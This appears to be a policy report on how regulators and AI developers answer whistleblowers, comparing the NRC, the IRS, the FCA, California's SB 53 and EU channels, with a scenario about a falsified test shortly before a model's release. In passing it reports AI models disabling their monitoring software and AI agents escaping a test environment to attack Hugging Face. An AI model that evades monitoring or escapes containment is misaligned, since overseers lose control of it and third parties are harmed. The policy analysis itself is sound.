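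For a technical safety report, the NRC's method gives the most useful feedback for the effort. The engineer learns whether the valve is safe and can challenge a mistake, and the NRC can still withhold details that would help an attacker. She would learn only that somebody had passed on her report from an IRS-style notice. The NRC leaves long gaps between letters, but it could fill them with brief status notices like those of the IRS with little extra work.

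### Did fuller feedback bring more or better reports?

The IRS received 5,660 submissions in 2024, down from 6,455 the year before but 14 per cent above the average of the previous four years. Those years all fell mostly or entirely after the 2019 reform, so the comparison doesn't show what the reform changed. People who report to the IRS can also earn large rewards, and news of a big payment could attract more of them than notices sent on time would.

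Money collected is an even slower measure. The IRS announced in July 2026 that whistleblowers' information had brought in $8 billion since 2007, up from $7.37 billion by September 2024. Much of the recent money comes from claims filed years ago, some before the notices existed.

An explanation doesn't always stop people from sending the same information again. The IRS Whistleblower Office says some people keep filing claims after it tells them it can't pursue their information, and some have filed hundreds based entirely on public sources. The office considers the burden of these repeat claims far greater than their value. The claims may come from a small group hoping for a reward, so they are weak evidence of how most whistleblowers react to a refusal.

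The FCA presented an increase in reports as evidence of confidence, whereas the NRC treats a sudden increase from one plant as a reason to check whether workers there have become afraid to raise problems with their managers. At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, allegations from people on site rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024. Inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the department that operates the reactors and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to take safety concerns up the chain of command. These workers must have thought the NRC worth contacting, but trouble inside the plant explains the timing of the increase better than the NRC's letters do, because the letters followed the same procedure everywhere.

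The amount of work on a site also affects the number of allegations. Allegations from on-site sources about two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia fell from 38 in 2021 to four in 2024, as construction ended. That drop is not evidence of a matching fall in workers' trust in the NRC.

The share of reports that prove correct is a better guide to quality, though it also depends on what people report and how hard officials look. In 2024 the NRC substantiated 18 per cent of the reactor allegations it closed, the lowest share in five years, after a high of 26 per cent in 2023. The NRC barely changed its procedure for answering people in that time, so worse feedback can't explain the fall. The NRC's trends report doesn't record whether people who received a closure letter were satisfied with it or later reported something else.

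## What replies are AI lab employees promised, and do they trust the channels?

California law requires the largest AI developers to send monthly updates to certain employees who report a catastrophic danger through the company's internal channel. It does not require the state's attorney general to reply to employees who report to his office, and the European Union's AI Office publishes no deadline for its replies. There is little evidence on how many employees trust these channels. Some AI insiders have gone public, but dismissals, restrictive contracts and the lack of a suitable channel explain the known cases better than an agency's failure to reply.

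### Monthly updates in California

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, regulates frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Large frontier developers must let certain employees report dangers to the company anonymously, and must send each reporter "a monthly update" on the status of the investigation and the actions the company has taken in response.

Suppose the brake engineer works for such a developer instead, testing new models. On 2 March she reports through the anonymous channel that a model keeps switching off the software that monitors it. She should hear from the company by about 2 April and every month after that, much more often than the NRC's procedure or the EU Directive requires.

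However, SB 53 sets no deadline for an acknowledgement or a final answer, and it doesn't require the company to give reasons. The company could write every month that it is still investigating and has taken no action, which would tell the engineer little. Its officers and directors might notice, because the company must share reports and its responses with them at least once a quarter, though it need not share them with any whom the reporter accuses.

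Few people have a right to these updates. SB 53 gives it to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A colleague in sales who came across the same problem would not qualify. The bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a year earlier defined employees more broadly, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

The report must also concern either a breach of the act's rules for developers or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping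 the control of its developer or user. The risk must be foreseeable and material, but the model need not have done any of these things yet.

The engineer can use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that her information shows such a danger. To be sure of the act's protection against retaliation, she must meet the stricter test of having "reasonable cause" for that belief. She could therefore be entitled to monthly updates on her report without being protected against retaliation for making it.

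A company that stops sending updates faces no obvious fine. The act sets penalties of up to $1 million for failures such as not reporting an incident or not publishing a required document, and missed updates are not listed. A court can award lawyers' fees to someone who wins a case under the whistleblower rules, but an anonymous reporter might have to reveal her name to bring one.

### What the agencies owe

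The engineer can also report to California's attorney general. The whistleblower rules in SB 53 don't require his office to acknowledge her report, update her or tell her the outcome. The office may pass the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency without telling her. The EU Directive, by contrast, requires an authority to inform the whistleblower when it passes a report on. California also exempts these reports from its public records law, which helps protect her but stops others from checking how the office handled them.

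From January 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly summary that anonymises and combines details from the employee reports his office has reviewed. The summary need not cover reports still awaiting review. He must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety or an employee's confidentiality, so the summary might be very short in a year with only two or three reports. Even from a full summary, an employee couldn't learn what the office had done about her own report.

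The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. At the end of November 2025, it opened an online reporting channel for people professionally connected to these companies, including employees, contractors and shareholders (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report anonymously and use a secure inbox to follow their report's progress and answer questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission already offered the same kind of two-way mailbox for tips about cartels.

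The Commission's page doesn't say when a message should appear in the inbox. The Directive's feedback deadlines apply to national authorities, and the AI Office isn't one. An engineer who finds her inbox empty after four months therefore can't tell whether the office is late. A separate complaints tool is open to members of the public with no connection to the company, but they can't complain anonymously, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

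When the AI Office opened its channel, the Commission warned that the law did not yet protect people from employer retaliation for breaking a confidentiality agreement to report. It said that reports about the AI Act would come under the Directive from 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. From that date, an AI company with 50 or more workers in an EU country should also have to give the Directive's normal feedback to workers who report a breach of the AI Act internally.

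| Who receives the report | Must it reply? | What the reporter can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer, under SB 53 | Yes | Status of the investigation and actions taken, every month |
| Employer with 50 or more workers, under the EU Directive | Yes | Acknowledgement within seven days, then follow-up and reasons within three months |
| California attorney general, under SB 53 | No | No individual reply; a yearly summary of all reviewed reports from January 2027 |
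| EU AI Office | No published deadline | An inbox for progress updates and questions |

An employee who distrusts her company and reports only to the attorney general gives up her right to regular updates on her report. She could report to both, but then her managers would learn of the concern. If she reported only to the SEC, for instance because the company had misled investors about its safety tests, she would normally hear nothing after the SEC acknowledged her report.

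### A federal bill and a threat to the state rule

No federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who disclose security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

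Grassley's bill would mainly protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The Legal 500 describes no duty on a company or agency to reply to them. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and that their leaders have not settled how they will handle AI policy.

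Another federal proposal could weaken California's rule. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said the draft would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a vote in December. It isn't clear whether the override would reach the monthly updates, which are in California's Labor Code, but SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it.

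### What the companies promise

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about their reporting policies. The possible answers to a question about deadlines ranged from having none to an acknowledgement within seven days, updates within 30 days and an outcome within 90, with a right to take the matter further if the company was late.

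The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that supports AI employees who raise concerns and lobbies companies to be more open. On its *AI Companies* campaign page, it rates companies on whether they publish these policies.

| Company | Its answer on deadlines | Is the policy public? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Yes, since October 2024 |
| xAI | None | No |
| Google DeepMind | Seven, 30 and 90 days, with a right to go to managers or regulators if the company is late | Google cites its public code of conduct; AIWI rates the policy as unpublished |
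| Anthropic | Appears to have left the question blank | AIWI rates it as unpublished, but Transformer reported in late 2025 that publication was imminent |
| Z.ai | Declined to answer the questions on whistleblowing | Unknown |

Google DeepMind made the strongest promise, but outsiders can't easily check it. Google told the institute that several internal policies besides its code of conduct cover whistleblowing. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. That evaluation covered Google, not DeepMind specifically, and neither source shows whether DeepMind employees receive replies on time.

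OpenAI has published its policy, so employees can see that it sets no deadlines. Yet it told the institute that it fully protects employees who report outside the company in several situations, including when the company misses its deadlines for an internal investigation. Without deadlines, that condition can't be met. OpenAI added that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies that enforce the law, which leaves it unclear how much protection an employee would have if she told a journalist. xAI says it protects only reports to a competent regulator.

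OpenAI and xAI answered before California began requiring monthly updates in January 2026. If they count as large frontier developers, they must now give covered employees those updates, whatever their policies promise. Employees who aren't covered still depend on company policy for updates.

The companies were more confident about the independence of the people who handle reports than about deadlines. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said these people could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Transformer's writer was sceptical of OpenAI's claim because its channels run through the legal team that would defend the company in a dispute. OpenAI told the institute that its board or audit committee, its compliance or legal department and its human resources department share responsibility for the channel. An employee can't tell from this list who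 would decide what she hears back about her report.

None of the six companies that AIWI rated (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, DeepMind and Mistral) publishes data on its whistleblowing reports, such as how many it received, what it did about them or how satisfied the reporters were. A new employee who wants to know whether reports lead to action therefore has to ask colleagues. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent published some statistics on whistleblowing cases. AI laboratories could do the same without revealing anything about their models.

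### What employees think of the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier AI companies. It reports that a large share of them did not know about or understand their company's reporting system, and that AI employees suspect a report would achieve nothing or even be a trap. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, how it found them or how many held each view.

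AIWI quotes two people from an anonymous survey of insiders. One was "not well-informed" about the procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. The other expected that using the official channels would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. Neither mentioned an unanswered report, so the only evidence that insiders think reporting is futile is AIWI's own summary. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group may also be more worried than their colleagues, while the most frightened may not talk to it at all.

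One former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically find out if an employee took a training course on the company's reporting process. If that is true, an employee there takes a risk just by learning how to report. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had sent the group a legal demand to stop its campaign for published policies. Koch didn't name the company, and it may have objected to how AIWI contacted its staff. Employees who heard about the letter might still wonder whether the company would welcome an internal report.

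AIWI has also developed a survey with Coventry University and is inviting employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take part. The survey takes about five minutes, or 15 with an optional second part. It covers how aware people are of concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and which channels exist. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

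That report should be better evidence about trust than two quotations, but it will have weaknesses. Employees choose whether to take part and can skip any question, including where they work. AIWI will use industry trivia and checks for inconsistent answers to screen out impostors, but it can't directly confirm that an anonymous respondent works at a laboratory. AIWI also says it will not compare companies, so the results may not show whether employees trust a company with deadlines more than one without them. The published list of topics doesn't include the most important question here, whether people who had already reported something received a reply.

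### How AI insiders came to go public

A Transformer journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers says almost all of them had tried and failed to use an official channel before they came to him. AIWI cites SEC figures from 2021 showing that three-quarters of reward recipients had first raised the matter inside their organisation. Neither group includes people who reported and then gave up. There appears to be no published case of an AI lab employee reporting a danger there to an agency, hearing nothing and going to the press for that reason.

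In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). They asked companies to set up an anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. SB 53 now provides part of such a channel, because the attorney general can receive reports of a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken the law.

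One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues, who write on behalf of AI whistleblowers, say OpenAI backed down after media coverage.

Other insiders used an official channel that year, complaining to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. The dispute made headlines in July 2024. OpenAI denied it had ever tried to stop staff from contacting regulators, and it published its reporting policy in October. Transformer doesn't say the insiders waited in vain for an answer, so there is no sign that silence from the SEC led to the publicity. Employees who followed these two disputes could reasonably have concluded that press coverage got results faster than an official report.

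A company's reply can also be a refusal to change course. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a letter from members of Congress that relied on the New York Times. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress on 31 August. If the account is accurate, the two employees received a reply with a reason but no remedy, and monthly updates of the kind that SB 53 requires would not have supplied one.

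Three OpenAI safety researchers went public that autumn after losing their jobs. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had spent months warning colleagues that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking. After the Hugging Face attack, he was the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was investigating the incident. In September, after an article described the design of a new OpenAI model, security staff began looking for the source of a leak. They asked Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found disappearing messages in some of their chats with an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

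OpenAI dismissed all three researchers on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that a week later the researchers published their accounts and a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation.

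The order of events suggests that the three spoke publicly because they were dismissed, not because a safety report went unanswered. The explanation they lacked was about their own conduct. On the safety question, OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that keeping advanced models open to monitoring needs an industry-wide commitment. Korbak had raised his concerns internally, but the published accounts don't mention a formal report to an agency or through the company's whistleblowing channel.

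The dismissals could deter other employees from using any channel. Wang worried that her former colleagues would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. This was a prediction, and nobody has measured whether it came true. The fear she described is of retaliation rather than of reports being ignored. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire employees who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

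AI laboratories increasingly use outside auditors to help manage safety. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access similar to its own employees' and told its employees to share information with them, except on some subjects such as the design of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research. However, SB 53's whistleblower rules protect reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who told METR about a danger would have to rely on another law or her employer's policy for protection.

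In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that outsiders can almost never prove retaliation in such a case, and that other employees notice. The accounts of her case also describe a disagreement and a dismissal rather than an unanswered report.

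At Meta, employees clearly went to officials before going public. Six gave the Senate information about child safety for a hearing in September 2025. Two testified in public and four stayed anonymous. Two of the four, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, came forward by name in July 2026, after a letter to Senator Grassley's office alleged that Meta had fired them for cooperating. This is Grassley's own account, published in EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026). The Senate had visibly responded to their information, so the alleged retaliation explains their decision better than a lack of response does. The case concerned social media rather than advanced AI models. Grassley, who chairs a Senate committee, also complained that Meta had still not fully answered a letter he sent in April 2025.

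The most prominent agency action so far doesn't seem to have begun with an employee's report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and no court has tested the allegations. The introduction to Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the danger of losing control of AI, but it doesn't mention any of them reporting to his office. If an OpenAI employee had reported poor monitoring to Bonta in August, SB 53 would not have required him to tell her about the investigation, and she might not have learned that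 his office was acting until the lawsuit appeared in the news.

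## How should an agency answer reports from AI labs?

An agency that receives a report from an AI lab employee should reply within days, tell her early whether it has the power to act, and time its later messages around the model's release. If it takes the three months that EU law allows, its first real answer may come after the public has the model. Randomised trials give some support for explaining a decision when a case closes. The other steps below are based on what regulators in other fields do, or on reasoning alone, because nobody appears to have tested different replies on AI whistleblowers.

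### Seven steps and the support for each

| Step | Kind of support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report within a day or two | Reasoning | She learns that the report arrived. No trial has compared an acknowledgement with silence. |
| Say at the start what the agency will never disclose | Reasoning and analogy | She is less likely to mistake a secret investigation for neglect. The NRC gives such a warning. |
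| Ask technical questions early | Reasoning | Officials may misunderstand the evidence, and the developer may soon replace the model. |
| Send updates on fixed dates, even when nothing has changed | Analogy | California requires monthly updates from large developers, and the NRC writes every 180 days. Nobody has measured the effect. |
| Close with the steps taken and the reasons | Data on satisfaction, not on later reports | Calls about dropped cases satisfied theft victims in London, though a similar trial in Israel found no effect. |
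| Offer a review | Analogy | The NRC reconsiders a case if the whistleblower objects. |
| Publish totals | Analogy | The FCA publishes how many reports it receives and what it does about them. |

An agency should warn whistleblowers in its first message that secrecy laws may limit what it can tell them. The FCA's *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q1* notes that the law "may limit the information we can share with whistleblowers", but few people will read a page of statistics before they report.

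The agency should ask its technical questions of everyone whose account is plausible, before it decides whether to investigate, so that a question doesn't reveal an investigation. Asking early also helps the agency avoid a mistake made by the FCA, which never asked a whistleblower for the further evidence they had offered.

Someone who did not work on the case should handle any review. A second look can catch errors, as the London police found when they phoned theft victims.

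An agency for AI labs may receive so few reports that publishing totals could identify someone. The FCA sorts its 1,252 closed cases into five outcomes, but if an AI agency did the same with 12 cases, one group might contain a single person. To reduce this risk, the agency could publish once a year, combine the figures for all developers and merge small groups. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, also recommends publishing how long cases take. An employee could use that figure to judge whether she is likely to get an answer before a release.

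### What is different about an AI lab

Very few people may know about a particular test. If only two employees saw a result before a colleague changed it, a letter that mentions that result could leave the developer with two suspects. The agency could ask the whistleblower to number her concerns and then refer only to the numbers, instead of restating the concerns as the NRC does.

Withholding a person's name may not keep it secret for long in the AI industry. OpenAI did not name the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026, but a journalist who had helped break the story soon did, according to Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers*. No letter from an agency contributed to their identification. Beri and Baker describe the industry as tight-knit, citing an essay about gossip among researchers in San Francisco.

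Trade secrets create a risk for the employee as well as the agency. A 2016 US law gives people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. An evaluator who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore risk a lawsuit if she describes the model's design. The agency can reduce that risk by telling her at the start which details to leave out. If it has the power, it can demand design documents from the developer instead, which also makes the source harder to guess. The agency must also keep anything that would help somebody get around a safeguard out of its own letters, much as the NRC limits what it writes about weaknesses in plant security.

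Some of the most serious dangers may be legal. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a lab whose own tests show that users can easily get a model to give extremely effective help with a biological weapon. If the lab releases the model anyway, it may not have broken any law. SB 53 now protects some employees who report this kind of catastrophic danger, but that protection does not by itself give California's attorney general the power to stop a release.

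Federal agencies have limited powers too. In June 2026 President Trump ordered them to develop a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would require the National Security Agency to review certain models before release. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but they could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

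An agency may also lack the staff to judge a technical report. The US government's small AI testing division has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the division has stopped publishing its research and that, according to two former officials, its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The division's job is to test models, but an agency that receives whistleblowers' reports might need its help to tell a falsified result from an innocent rerun. One critic's forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts that a federal bill from July 2026, which could still change, would produce another "unprepared, underpowered office".

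Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies have technical AI expertise or ready access to it. Outside experts could provide it, but the industry is small, so they may have worked at the same lab or know the people on the evaluator's team. The agency can reduce this risk by asking them a technical question without revealing the accusation or naming the lab. It should also tell the evaluator before sharing her report with another part of government, so that she knows who will read her answers.

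A single report may also interest several agencies. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Her office can already use laws on data security and hacking, and from January 2027 can also enforce the state's new AI safety law. An evaluator with evidence of a falsified test might reasonably write to New York, California, the SEC and the EU's AI Office, and each could assume that another was dealing with it.

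Every agency should ask a whistleblower whom else she has told. With her consent, the agencies could agree on one to lead the case and write to her. If secrecy laws prevent them from sharing information, each should tell her so, because she might otherwise believe that they are working together. They should also mark shared reports in their statistics, so that one report sent to three agencies isn't counted as three.

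### A falsified test 50 days before release

Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples evaluates models at an AI developer. She discovers that a colleague has changed a model's safety test result from a fail to a pass. The developer plans to release the model in 50 days. She reports this to an agency that can demand the developer's records but can't delay the release.

Fifty days is a realistic period in this industry. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that 17 models had taken the lead on its capabilities index since OpenAI's GPT-4, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and no later model has led for 100. The median covers all developers, so any one of them will usually release leading models less often. Epoch also counts every increase in score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin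 of error.

The agency acknowledges the report on day 1. The table shows what it could say after that without revealing whether it has opened an investigation.

| Day | What the agency could tell the evaluator | What the reply leaves time for |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A specialist has read the report. The agency can demand records but can't delay a release. It will never disclose other people's evidence or the developer's secrets. Where would the original results be, and who could normally change them? The next message will come by day 30. | Securing records, and asking government testers to repeat the test |
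| 30 | The case is open, and the specialist has read her answers. Half of all cases take longer than a stated number of days. These other bodies can also receive her report. | Reporting to another agency or to the developer's board before the release |
| 50 | The release does not close the case. She can call a named contact if she learns of any harm. If the developer already knows about the inquiry, the agency has contacted it. | Correcting the published test results |
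| 90 | The case is closed, with the steps taken, the reasons and how to ask for a review. Otherwise, it is still open and the next message will come by a stated date. | Preventing the same problem in the next model |

The agency should not tell the whistleblower when it expects her case to end. If that forecast reached the developer, its managers would know how long they probably had before the case ended. Giving her the median length of all cases is safer and still gives her some idea of whether to expect a result before the release.

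The questions on day 7 are urgent because the government has limited time to test the model. Suppose the developer takes part in the voluntary framework, gives the government the full 30 days, and shares the model with other partners on the day of release. Government testers would get access on day 20. If the agency understood the report by then, it could ask them to repeat the falsified test along with several others, so that the choice of tests would not identify her. An agency that waited until day 30 to ask its first question would lose a third of the testing period.

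A three-month limit doesn't require any of this. An authority that followed only the EU Directive's deadlines could acknowledge the report on day 7 and give its first feedback around day 90, when the model would have been public for 40 days. If the developer had also published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people could have made copies that no regulator can recall. Two other developers might have taken the lead in the meantime.

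A better deadline would depend on the release date. The agency could explain its powers within seven days and send a further update at least 20 days before the release, or by day 30 in this example. If the evaluator wrote only ten days before the release, the agency would need to explain its powers and give the update in one conversation as soon as possible. She may not know the exact date, and developers often change their plans, so the agency should ask her to report any change.

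Even the late message on day 90 has some value, because an evaluator tests one model after another and could see the same colleague change another result within weeks. Whether she reports it could depend on what happened to her first report. Because AI evaluators may have several occasions to report, they are also a promising group for studying repeat reports, although there are few of them.

### When the honest answer is "we cannot act"

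Suppose instead that nobody falsified anything, and the evaluator reports that the model passed every test but that the tests would miss a dangerous ability. If no law requires better tests, the agency may have no power to act. It can tell her so on day 7, because the answer depends on what she alleges, not on what investigators have found. For the same reason, the answer would reveal little to a dishonest executive who sent in the same allegation.

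An employee who receives this answer has less reason to wait, and she may go to a journalist sooner than if the agency had sent her something vague. Tyler Shultz got a clear reply from New York State and still became a journalist's source on Theranos. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wants more staff at AI companies to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak in public, partly because there often won't be time to wait for governments. An employee who already agrees with him could take the agency's letter as confirmation.

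Nobody has measured how often this happens, but the number of extra disclosures might be small. The Australian figures suggest that at most about 3 in 100 unanswered whistleblowers go to the media. If candid refusals doubled that to 6 in 100, an agency that sent 20 of them a year would cause about one extra public disclosure every 20 months. The rate could be much higher for AI labs, because journalists are very interested in them and their employees may believe that many lives are at stake.

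A single disclosure could do harm if it included instructions for reproducing a dangerous capability. The employee could also lose her job for making it. Ganz and Koch advise against trying to protect public disclosures in US law, because they consider such protection unprecedented there. But where no official body can act, publicity may be the only way to pressure the developer, so disclosing earlier isn't always worse.

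A vague letter would be a poor way to keep her quiet, because she would discover the truth when the developer released the model and would then have good reason to distrust the agency. A candid answer on day 7 would leave her 43 days to try somebody else. The agency should name other bodies that may have the power to act and offer to forward her report to them. It could mention that legislators can change the law. It should also suggest that she see a lawyer before speaking publicly, without telling her whether to speak.

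Shaw and colleagues found that people tend to accept a refusal better when its cause is outside the decision-maker's control, but it is unclear whether that holds for someone who fears a catastrophe. If an agency has the power to act but has decided not to, it should say so.

If the agency lacks the proof to act, it should tell the whistleblower what kind of evidence would help. According to Wiblin, Anthropic has privately circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could halt a model's training only by proving an imminent risk in court. The government would have to explain specifically how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm. Under a law like that, an evaluator's answers to technical questions might decide whether the government could act.

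### Cost, raised expectations and weak reports

The procedure above needs two individual letters for each report, one about the agency's powers and one at the end. If we assume that each letter takes two hours, an agency that received 1,375 reports a year, as the FCA did in 2025/26, would need 5,500 hours to write them, or about three full-time employees. The standard updates would add a little more.

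An agency that dealt only with AI labs would probably receive far fewer reports. Writing two letters for each of 100 reports would take 400 hours, less than three months of one person's work. The agency would spend more on specialists than on letters, but it would need the specialists to assess reports even if it sent no letters.

Writing an individual letter for every tip would take the SEC a lot of staff time. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and one critic counts only 30 to 50 staff to sift them, according to Beri and Baker. At two hours per letter, the task would take nearly 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 27 people. If staff instead chose a reason from a list and sent a standard letter, at ten minutes per tip, just over two people could do it.

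Promising replies also raises expectations. An employee told to expect a message by day 30 will draw a worse conclusion from silence on day 31 than one who was promised nothing. The agency should therefore promise only dates it can meet even when the investigator is ill or busy. It should also explain that the message may come before any decision has been made.

The FCA's experience suggests that an agency can promise feedback without attracting many weak reports. The FCA sends letters when it closes cases, and in 2025/26 it put only 2 per cent of closed cases in the category for duplicates, reports with very little detail and matters outside its remit. In another 3 per cent, the reports did not indicate harm. The true share of weak reports could be higher, because more than half of the cases "informed our work" without leading to direct action, and the FCA doesn't say how useful each one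 was. Money is probably a stronger attraction than a letter, so an AI whistleblower office should expect more speculative reports if it pays the large rewards that Beri and Baker recommend.

The agency should keep its replies general because they may leak and because many AI lab employees own part of their company. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If the agency told an evaluator that it was about to act against her employer, she or anyone else who saw the letter could sell shares before their value fell.

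### Proposals for an AI whistleblower office

Most published proposals focus on getting information to the government and protecting those who supply it. Bullock and Arnold (2025) recommended a secure hotline or office in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report about advanced AI. They argued that it would give whistleblowers "greater assurance" that the government would put their information to good use. They wanted procedures for receiving, processing, sharing and acting on reports, but did not mention telling the whistleblower what happened. Without that feedback, she would have to trust that the government had used her information well.

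The Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock and Arnold worked, made a similar proposal for federal law. The proposed office would be responsible for "receiving, processing, and perhaps responding to" reports. The proposal does not specify when the office should respond, or whether "responding" means writing to the employee or acting against the danger.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office, including rewards, anonymous reporting and enough staff to process tips well. None covers replies to whistleblowers, even though many of the famous whistleblowers they studied had doubted that anyone would act. They suggest building trust through public endorsements from officials and industry leaders. Unlike a private reply, an endorsement could reach people who have never reported anything, but an employee who has already reported would learn more from an account of how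 the office handled her case. The anonymous online platform they propose could also carry replies if it let messages go both ways.

Ganz and Koch come closest to proposing a full feedback procedure. They recommend that an agency acknowledge a report and give substantive feedback within set periods, citing the EU's limits of seven days for acknowledgement and three months for feedback as examples. They recommend monthly updates for reports made through a company's internal channel. They also want whistleblowers to have opportunities to contribute to investigations, and agencies to publish the number of cases and their outcomes.

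The guide justifies the deadlines by arguing that without them, potential whistleblowers tend to believe that nothing will happen. It calls this belief the "primary deterrent" to whistleblowing. Surveys suggest that the belief is common, but none has shown that deadlines reduce it. The guide also leaves open what an agency should write when it has no power to act, and how several agencies should divide the work of replying.

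The same writers' advice to Congress doesn't address the lack of feedback either. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues, who include Ganz and Koch, identified three gaps in the federal bills. The bills do nothing to stop companies from imposing silencing agreements in the first place, they leave out unpaid outside testers, and they don't clearly protect employees' shares. If Congress closed all three gaps, an evaluator could report a falsified test at much less risk to herself, but she might still have no answer from the agency on the day of the release.
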